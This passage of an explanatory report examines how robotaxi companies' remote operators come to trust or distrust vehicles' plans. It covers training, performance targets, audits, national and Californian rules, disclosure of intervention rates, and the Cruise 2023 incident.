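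Missy Cummings, who led the Duke dispatch study, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Koopman says regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Relying on backup staff alone would be expensive. In the invented fleet above, handling ten times the usual requests would take 180 more agents, who would be idle on most days. Cutting unnecessary requests is cheaper, but an earthquake would also produce many necessary ones.

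### The regulator's letter of July 2026

NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles on July 8 about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. It said vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency rejected the description of such scenes as rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a functional insufficiency. It said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions and would use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety problems.

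The letter names no company and gives no count of incidents, so it doesn't show how common the problem is or whether it is getting worse. It focuses on what vehicles detect and doesn't cover hotlines or the number of remote staff. A fleet whose vehicles recognise every fire engine could still leave a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. A bill introduced in Congress after the letter would fill part of this gap by requiring emergency hotlines, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

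Detecting unusual situations also remains a problem. On November 6, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a driverless Waymo vehicle tried to pass them. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that officers used their cars to block it and that the patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. In the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, vehicles waited for remote agents at intersections they could probably have crossed.

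## How do training, performance targets and audits shape reliance?

A company controls what its operators learn before they answer a request, how it scores their answers and what happens after a mistake. These choices can affect how readily operators accept a vehicle's plan. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reading six comments from earlier users changed how much people trusted an automated planner.

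### The priming experiment

In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) studied *priming*, which here means giving people a good or bad impression of a system before they use it. Clare's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), describes the experiment in full.

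Each of 48 students and researchers supervised four simulated vehicles in two 20-minute missions. The vehicles searched for ten hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed it. An automated planner assigned the tasks. Participants could not give a task to a particular vehicle, but they could add places to search and ask for a new plan. The planner was good but imperfect. The vehicles covered 56% of the area in a run where the operator only followed its plans, and an average of 63% when the participants supervised them.

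After training, a third of the participants read favourable comments, a third read unfavourable ones, and the rest read none. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) quotes examples of both, such as "The system is easy to use and intuitive to work with" and "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler."

Before the missions, people who had read favourable comments trusted the planner about 14% more than those who had read nothing. Unfavourable comments did not lower trust significantly. A questionnaire at the end found no difference between the groups, so the effect probably wore off as people saw the planner work. (The final questionnaire was longer than the single rating used during the missions, which could also explain some of the change.)

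Clare predicted that sceptical participants would correct the planner more often and cover more ground. Across all 48 people, the comments made no significant difference to the area covered, but they may have affected safety. Participants destroyed a friendly target or fired when the rules forbade it in 14 missions, 11 of them run by the group that had read unfavourable comments. That group also answered two of five messages more slowly than the group that had read favourable ones. Clare's preferred explanation is that they had less attention to spare and missed or misread instructions. If so, making operators more suspicious of one system can leave them less able to do their other tasks.

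### The gamers

Priming had a clearer effect on the 18 participants who played computer or video games at least weekly. These gamers trusted the planner more than the other participants did at first, but their trust gradually fell to the same level. Gamers who had read unfavourable comments asked for new plans and added searches more often than those who had read favourable ones, and covered about 10% more of the area. Among the other participants, the comments changed reported trust but not behaviour or performance.

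The published paper's main result, the 10% figure, compares only five gamers with six others. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The analysis also appears to count each person's two missions as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

It is also unclear which comments were responsible. Favourable comments raised gamers' trust in the planner considerably, but gamers who read unfavourable ones did not trust it significantly less than those who read nothing. A company may therefore do better to stop praising its vehicles to new operators than to start criticising them.

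Clare and colleagues suggest priming people during training, and repeatedly during missions, to counter overtrust. This could work where people can often improve on the automation, as they could in this study. But if a vehicle's plans are right 998 times in 1,000, a general warning would probably produce many more needless overrides than useful ones. The results don't justify avoiding gamers when hiring, since gamers worked faster and kept better track of targets.

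### What the companies do

The companies' letters to Senator Markey describe very different ways of managing operators:

| Company | What it measures | What follows a mistake | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Correctness and handling time | Immediate loss of certification, then remedial training | Shifts of about 9 hours |
| Aurora | Efficiency and performance with its tools | An investigation of how the error arose, which may change tools or procedures | 12-hour day or night shifts |
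| Tesla | Whether the operator acted correctly in randomly chosen cases | Removal from duty for coaching, if the audit finds a gap in knowledge | 7.5 hours of active work |
| May Mobility | Accuracy, decisions and use of procedures | Counselling and a simulation of the event, with dismissal for severe or persistent errors | About 7 hours of active work |
| Motional | Completed requests, and time taken to connect and resolve them | Not given | Not given |

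Waymo's agents must pass a test for each type of request before they answer it live, and the software blocks tools they are not certified to use. They recertify every six months. Team leads coach them monthly, using a sample of their past answers.

Certifying agents separately for each type of request makes sense because their trust in the vehicle should depend on the task. An agent who is good at judging whether a car is clean may know little about when its suggested paths go wrong. Whether certification improves calibration depends on the test questions. If the vehicle is right in 47 of 50 questions, an agent who always agrees with it scores 94% without showing any ability to spot its errors.

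### What a handling-time target rewards

Fast answers help when vehicles are waiting, but operators can usually accept a vehicle's proposal more quickly than they can spot an error in it and suggest an alternative.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 plans are wrong. One operator approves every plan after 5 seconds. Another catches all 10 errors, spending 40 seconds on each wrong plan and 15 seconds on each of the others.

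| Operator | Average handling time | Correct answers | Wrong plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 5 seconds | 99% | 10 |
| Checks everything | About 15 seconds | 100% | 0 |

The careful operator takes three times as long as the careless one and is correct one percentage point more often. A team lead who reviews 20 random answers from each has an 82% chance of finding no errors by the careless operator. In that case, both operators have a perfect record in the review, and the careless one is faster.

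This is an argument about incentives, and there is no public evidence that Waymo's agents behave this way. Waymo has not disclosed its time targets, how it weighs speed against correctness, or whether pay depends on either. It could avoid much of the problem by reviewing more of the cases in which the vehicle was wrong.

The closest experimental evidence comes from another part of Clare's study. Participants saw a chart of the area they had covered, with a line that supposedly showed the average of earlier users. The line ended at 53% of the area for half the participants and at 77% for the other half. The higher line did not lead people to intervene more or cover more ground, but it reduced their confidence in their own performance by 30%. In written comments, 79% of those with the higher line mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those with the lower line.

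People shown the higher line also responded faster to two of five messages. They may have been concentrating harder, or turned to a task they could do well because the main one felt hopeless. The second explanation resembles the concern about handling time, that operators improve whatever is easiest to improve, but the line on the chart had no consequences for anyone's job. The group with the lower line also happened to include more people who gamed frequently, and they tended to rate performance more highly, so the line may not explain all of the difference.

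### Penalties and silence

Waymo's instant decertification keeps an agent who has made a mistake away from live requests until they have had more training. This makes sense if the mistake reveals a gap in knowledge. But even an agent with well-calibrated trust will sometimes approve a wrong plan, and decertifying agents for every such mistake may make them too cautious.

In the earlier example, a wrong acceptance was 99 times as harmful as a needless intervention, so the operator should accept plans with less than a 1 in 100 chance of error. If the threat of losing certification makes a wrong acceptance feel 999 times as bad, the operator will accept only plans with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. They will then reject a plan with a 1 in 200 chance of error, which the company would want them to accept.

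The effect on reliance depends on which mistakes the company punishes. Needless stops are easier to overlook than crashes, so the company probably punishes mostly wrong approvals and so encourages operators to refuse. Pressure to answer quickly encourages them to approve, but the two pressures needn't cancel out. An operator might approve ordinary-looking scenes too quickly and refuse anything that looks dangerous.

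A penalty can also discourage people from admitting doubts. An agent who realises they misread a school bus has a reason to keep quiet if speaking up means losing certification. Waymo has not said whether it treats mistakes that agents report themselves more leniently. Aurora forbids retaliation against employees who report fatigue or safety concerns, and it examines tools and procedures as well as the person when it investigates errors. These policies should make reporting easier, although Aurora has not published how many errors its specialists report.

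Evidence from other workplaces supports only part of this argument. In *Fatigue Risk Management*, the European aviation regulator EASA describes limits on hours as a baseline and says that managing fatigue also requires monitoring and reporting. This supports protecting people who report being tired, but it doesn't show that decertification makes remote operators hide mistakes, which remains conjecture. The study of British rail signallers can't resolve this question either, because it did not compare different targets or penalties.

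### Long shifts

Aurora's specialists alternate between three and four 12-hour days a week, an average of 42 hours. Two teams can cover a whole day this way, with fewer handovers than three teams would need. But a specialist may have to judge an unusual road closure in their twelfth hour at work, possibly at night.

Aurora gives its staff fatigue training and time off for fatigue, and tells them to leave their desks during breaks. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo encourages tired agents to log out, and its software then stops sending them requests. When breaks are voluntary, an agent with a time target or a long queue may skip them.

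Fatigue could increase reliance, because approving a plan takes less effort than looking for a better one. It could also make operators slow or careless without changing their trust. A company could investigate by comparing how often operators catch wrong plans in the first and last hours of a shift. Average handling time would be a poor substitute, since a tired operator who approves everything may be fast.

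### Training people to know where vehicles fail

The comments in the priming experiment raised or lowered people's opinion of the planner as a whole. Good training should instead change trust by different amounts in different situations. Suppose a vehicle's plans are wrong 1 time in 20 at roadworks and 1 time in 1,000 elsewhere. An operator who knows this can check the roadworks plans thoroughly and approve most others quickly, whereas an operator who has only heard that the vehicle "sometimes makes mistakes" can't tell which plans need more checking.

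Waymo's training includes lectures on what its driving system can do, and the study of rail signallers gives this approach some support. Training also has to change when the software does. Waymo released the software behind its school bus recall in August 2025 and had updated it by November, so an agent who recertified in July and January could have had no training on that version, unless sessions between those dates covered it. Zoox says it gives extra training when its tools change or its service area grows.

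Operators should also learn the limits of their view. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* is a voluntary scheme for people who oversee autonomous ships from shore. Its *RO Competency Tables* require operators to assess information critically before acting, recognise information they can't act on, and understand what may impair their awareness. A robotaxi operator needs the same skills when the video freezes or sun glare hides a traffic signal.

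Replaying real events shows operators the outcome, which they often don't see in live work. Waymo trains agents on recordings of real events, and May Mobility builds simulations of requests that its staff could have handled better. If the lessons are mostly about failures, however, they may have the same effect as the unfavourable comments. Trainers can reduce this risk by including ordinary successes and telling operators how common each kind of failure is.

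### Inserting known test cases

The most direct way to measure reliance is to slip recorded requests with known answers into an operator's normal work, then count how often the operator accepts wrong proposals and how often they reject sound ones. None of the seven letters to Senator Markey describes such checks during live shifts, though Zoox says it regularly tests its operators.

Suppose an operator answers 2,000 requests a month and 1 plan in 1,000 is wrong. Two wrong plans a month are too few to judge the operator by. If the company adds 20 wrong plans and the operator accepts four, the estimated rate of wrong acceptance is 20%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The estimate for a whole team would be much more precise.

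Adding those 20 tests would also raise the share of wrong plans that operators see from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 92. Operators may become more alert, but they may also start overriding sound plans because the vehicles seem worse than they are. The company should tell operators the real error rate, add only as many wrong plans as it needs, and suspend the tests when vehicles are waiting. It should also use the results mainly for coaching, because if operators lose their certification for failing a test, their safest strategy is to reject any plan that might be one.

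### The TÜV SÜD audit

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditors examined how Waymo trains its agents and puts its procedures into practice, and watched the work at a site for several days. They also checked cybersecurity and whether the agents' work counted as assistance or remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the industry best practice AVSC published in 2023.

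The audit is useful evidence that the training and procedures exist in practice as well as in Waymo's documents, but it is much weaker evidence about trust. Waymo's announcement includes no rates of wrong approvals or needless rejections, and no comparison between sites or types of request. Watching agents for a few days would reveal little about these rates unless the auditors knew the correct response to each request, because wrong proposals are rare and a mistaken approval looks much like a correct one. Agents may also take more care when an auditor is present.

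About two months after the announcement, the agent in Michigan told a Waymo vehicle that a school bus had no active signals. TÜV SÜD could still have been right, because agents can make mistakes even when the company follows its procedures. One error is also not enough to estimate how often agents make them.

A future audit could give agents at all four of Waymo's sites the same recorded requests, including wrong proposals, at different hours of their shifts. Correa Jullian, Cohen D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, set out a method for deriving safety metrics for automated trucks, covering people from safety drivers to remote operators. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), published nine months after Waymo announced its audit, gives auditors a newer benchmark and covers how companies train, qualify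 and assess remote assistants.

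## What do law and standards require, and what must companies disclose?

The TÜV SÜD audit was voluntary, and Waymo chose what to publish from it. A law can require more, such as specific duties for operators or company reports on how often operators step in. Germany requires both to some extent, but the reports go to the authorities, not the public. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, and California's new law deals mainly with vehicles that get in the way.

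### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided a technical supervisor can intervene from outside the vehicle. The vehicle's registered keeper, normally the company, must also buy liability insurance for the supervisor, according to the Library of Congress (2021).

Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909, last amended in May 2026), sets out the supervisor's duties. A vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor data about the situation. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.

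Under this wording, a supervisor can breach the duty by trusting too much or too little. A supervisor who approves a manoeuvre based on a frozen picture breaches it, and so does one who refuses a plainly safe manoeuvre. The act doesn't define how sure the supervisor must be.

A supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and stop in a minimal risk condition if carrying it out would endanger anyone. This makes the American companies' assurances about unsafe advice a legal requirement, but only for danger to people. The vehicle could still act on a mistake about a traffic rule, like the one in Austin, if it detected nobody in its path.

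The supervisor or a passenger can switch off the driving system at any time, and the vehicle then stops in the safest place it can. This gives the supervisor much more power to override the vehicle than Waymo's agents have. But the supervisor only has to use that power when the vehicle signals a need, and nobody has to watch the vehicle between signals, so a vehicle that fails to detect its own mistake may keep driving.

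A separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets the qualifications for supervisors and their assistants. A supervisor needs a degree or technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that vehicle class. Supervisors may use assistants who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train these assistants at least once a year, including on important changes to the vehicle, and the training ends with a practical test on simulated faults. Assistants who approve manoeuvres also need a driving licence.

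Of the requirements in these rules, the yearly test comes closest to measuring reliance. It could show whether people respond correctly when something goes wrong. But if every exercise contains a fault, a person who distrusts everything will pass, and the test won't show whether they leave sound plans alone. Yearly sessions may also come too late to cover software updates, unless the manufacturer considers each update important enough for extra training.

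After a vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped, and whether it needed to, before letting it continue. This guards against supervisors approving restarts without thinking, but it would be slow in a mass failure. If 100 vehicles stopped at once and each investigation took 5 minutes, one supervisor would need more than eight hours. The ordinance makes an exception for vehicles that endanger or obstruct traffic, which the company must remove at once. The supervisor then investigates afterwards from the recorded data.

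### Other national rules

France also requires anyone who intervenes remotely to have authorisation and a driving licence for the category of vehicle, according to DGITM (2024), a department of the French transport ministry. An August 2022 decree separates the operator, who intervenes, from a supervisor, who checks that the procedures are followed. The supervisor could help catch operators who have begun to approve plans out of habit.

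Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services since April 2023. The person in charge of a service may work remotely, but must then keep checking that the monitoring equipment works and end the automated operation if it doesn't. This duty is sensible because a remote operator might otherwise trust a frozen image.

China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers, provided there is at least one officer for every three vehicles. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 officers on duty under that ratio, compared with Waymo's 70. More staff would shorten queues, but participants in the Coventry experiment tended to micromanage when they had a fleet of three vehicles. A minimum ratio doesn't reflect how often the vehicles need help or what the staff do for them.

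Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed company must oversee any vehicle that travels with nobody on board responsible for it. The company is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This duty seems broader than answering a vehicle's requests for help, although the company could presumably leave much of the detection to software. Most of the detail depends on later regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

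| Country | What remote staff must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Approve safe manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, and switch it off when it signals a need | In force |
| France | Intervene according to set procedures, with a supervisor checking that they are followed | In force |
| Japan | Keep checking the remote monitoring equipment, and end the operation if it fails | In force |
| China | Look after no more than three vehicles each | Trial guidelines |
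| Britain | Detect and respond to problems on behalf of a licensed company | Awaiting detailed regulations |

Germany is the only country in the table whose rule describes the decision an operator must make about a vehicle's plan. The others mostly regulate who does the work, how many people do it, or what equipment they use.

### The United Nations regulation

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The text will become a binding UN regulation at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

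The rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on a manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once the vehicle is on the road, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could, in principle, include its remote staff in that safety case, but the drafters left remote assistance for later. The text refers to remote activities 19 times and defines only one of them, "remote termination", as GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* notes in its summary of a proposal for the next version.

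The regulation uses both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and the working group could not agree on definitions. According to a proposed note summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the two terms were never meant to differ. Both refer to helping a vehicle with a tactical choice while it continues to do all of the driving, which SAE International calls remote assistance. Countries that adopt the regulation will therefore get common rules for the vehicle but very little about the person advising it.

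### California's Senate Bill 1246

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on September 30, 2026, and its provisions take effect on July 1, 2028. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for the type of vehicle they drive.

This rule covers only remote drivers. An earlier version applied the same requirement to remote assistants, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The narrower wording matters most for Waymo, because its agents only advise and about half of them work in the Philippines. The final rule apparently does not apply to them, but it does apply to Tesla's operators because they can drive.

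The early draft also required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, the same ratio as in China. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the ratio ignored how often vehicles ask for help and treated driving and advising as the same job. Both objections seem right. The enacted law instead requires that a company's communications can support the maximum number of remote sessions at once. That would help if the connection were the bottleneck, but in the San Francisco power cut Waymo's vehicles seem to have waited mainly for people. A June version would have required enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call. According to its summary, the final law's staffing duty applies to *local incident technicians*, the people a company sends to the street.

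Companies must dispatch these technicians immediately after a crash, or when an emergency worker or 911 centre asks for one. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) adds that a technician must be able to move the vehicle manually or tow it. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has until July 2028 to set reasonable response times. If a vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, a city or county can sue for up to $10,000 per vehicle.

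Some duties took effect on July 1, 2026. Companies must now answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles away from an area within two minutes of an official message. During the power cut just over six months earlier, a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone to Waymo.

In a systemwide failure, a company must immediately tell local authorities where its vehicles are and what condition they are in, and send technicians to those it can't recover remotely. The June version of the bill defined such a failure as almost any event that could affect several vehicles with the same software. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned in its analysis, *SB 1246* (2026), that emergency centres could receive a stream of notices about minor incidents. Dispatchers who get many needless notices may respond less to the next one, as operators do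 with false alarms. The final law covers only failures that may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews, which should reduce the number of notices.

When a commercial vehicle has no manual controls, the law also requires operators to be able to move it as an emergency worker directs, put it in neutral so that the worker can push it, or turn it off and keep it still. A firefighter beside the vehicle can often see more than its cameras show, so this adds a useful third judgement to those of the operator and the ADS. The summary does not cover what happens if the firefighter and the operator want the vehicle to move but the ADS detects an obstacle.

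### Federal rules

The US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3, 2026. According to the Legal 500, the strategy previews later rules but creates no binding duties itself. The House bill on emergency hotlines would also set minimum standards for how vehicles deal with emergency crews, but Congress is unlikely to act on it before the current session ends.

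Senator Markey has gone further on remote staff, so far without results. On March 31, he promised a bill covering remote operators' location and qualifications, connection delays, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. By early December, there was no public sign that he had introduced the bill. His separate AV Safety Data Act, from January 2026, would require companies to report miles driven, injuries and unplanned stoppages (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

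The senator's office argues that a US driving licence is the basic proof that someone knows the rules of American roads. Waymo's overseas agents need only a local licence. The office found one other exception, at Motional, where a few operators could not get a licence because of a physical disability. Knowing the rules matters when an operator judges whether a vehicle may cross a line or pass a bus. But an ordinary driving test doesn't cover how a particular vehicle fails or what its cameras miss. Germany's combination of a licence and regular training from the manufacturer covers more of the job.

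### Voluntary guidance

Companies that want more detailed guidance have to use voluntary documents. The best known in the United States is the AVSC best practice of November 2023, which describes what remote assistance is, what triggers it and how to organise it. TÜV SÜD used it as the benchmark for its audit of Waymo. The best practice may also gain some official standing, because the proposed note on the UN rules refers to it.

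The British Standards Institution (BSI) publishes two guides to the remote operation of vehicles, Flex 1886 on the system and Flex 1887 on human factors. Both offer recommendations, so a company that follows them only loosely does not formally fail them. BSI's vocabulary differs slightly from SAE International's, because BSI (2023) uses "remote" only for someone beyond line of sight of the vehicle. A worker who walks beside a shuttle with a handheld controller would not be a remote driver in that sense.

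No law or guide in this field appears to set a test for operators' trust or for how well that trust matches the vehicle's reliability. Some rules cover factors that affect trust, such as training, the data an operator receives and the number of vehicles each operator handles. A company could comply with all of them while its operators approved nearly every wrong plan. A test would need separate limits on how often operators approve wrong plans and how often they refuse sound ones.

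### How often do operators help?

All seven companies declined to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote operators help the vehicles. His office says the public cannot judge how autonomous a vehicle is without that figure. It considers Tesla's refusal especially worrying because Tesla's operators can drive its vehicles remotely.

The companies refuse mainly because they regard the figures as trade secrets and think the numbers would mislead, since no two companies count the same thing. The concern about trade secrets has some merit, because a rival could use the figures to estimate a company's costs and the weak points of its software, but it isn't a reason to withhold them from regulators, who could see them in confidence.

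The second reason is better. Suppose one company's vehicles ask early and often, while another's ask only when they are stuck:

| Per 1,000 miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 40 |
| Resolved by the vehicle before an answer arrives | 180 | 0 |
| Requests in which the vehicle needs the answer | 20 | 40 |

Company A's vehicles request help five times as often but depend on people half as much. If newspapers ranked companies by the first row, Company A could rise by having its vehicles request help less often, even when an answer would have prevented a mistake such as driving past a stopped school bus.

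This is a good argument for publishing the third row along with the first, rather than withholding both. Besides the share of answers that changed the vehicle's plan, companies could publish how often the answers were wrong. They could also publish unplanned stoppages, which the AV Safety Data Act would cover. Stoppages are easier to compare across companies because a vehicle standing in the road is the same event whatever its company calls it.

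Without good figures, people use bad ones. Schwindt and colleagues cite an estimate by Noah Goodall from 2020 that fewer than 400 people in control centres could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers. It rested on one intervention by a human for every 17,847 kilometres that Waymo's cars drove. That number seems to come from California's reports on test drivers taking over from the software, which are a different thing from requests for remote help. At Waymo's ratio in February 2026, 400 people would support about 17,000 vehicles. Even if only a tenth of the Uber drivers were on the road at any moment, the estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 20. (Some of that gap may be spare capacity, since Waymo doesn't disclose how busy its agents are.)

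German law shows that companies can at least collect the data. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must record the number and times of approved manoeuvres, the commands sent from outside and the delay on the link. The keeper must give these records to the authorities when they need them for their work. The federal motor transport authority may share anonymous data with universities for research, and people with a legal claim after a crash can demand the relevant records. This seems a reasonable compromise between publishing everything and disclosing nothing. The required records don't include whether each approval turned out to be right, so a researcher measuring calibration would have to match the approvals with what the vehicle did next.

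Under Senate Bill 1246, California will publish quarterly statistics for each company, including crashes, obstructions and technicians' response times. The official summary does not list the number of requests for remote help.

### Cruise and the California regulators

In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, disclosed that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex city driving. Cruise also said that its cars opened a remote session about every four or five miles, often before it was clear they needed one. The second figure makes the cars sound much more dependent on remote help than the first does, though both describe the same fleet.

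By then Cruise had lost its permission to run driverless cars in California. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording.

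The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing both the safety of the vehicles and misrepresentation by the company. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it aloud.

Regulators can't check most of what happens on the road, so they depend on a company's account much as a remote operator depends on what a vehicle shows on screen. Once the DMV believed Cruise had left out the worst part of one crash, it had reason to doubt the company's reports of crashes it had heard about from no one else. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding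 its robotaxi service the following month.

Under Britain's 2024 act, a company commits a crime if it gives the government false information about a vehicle's safety or withholds information it was required to provide. The penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.
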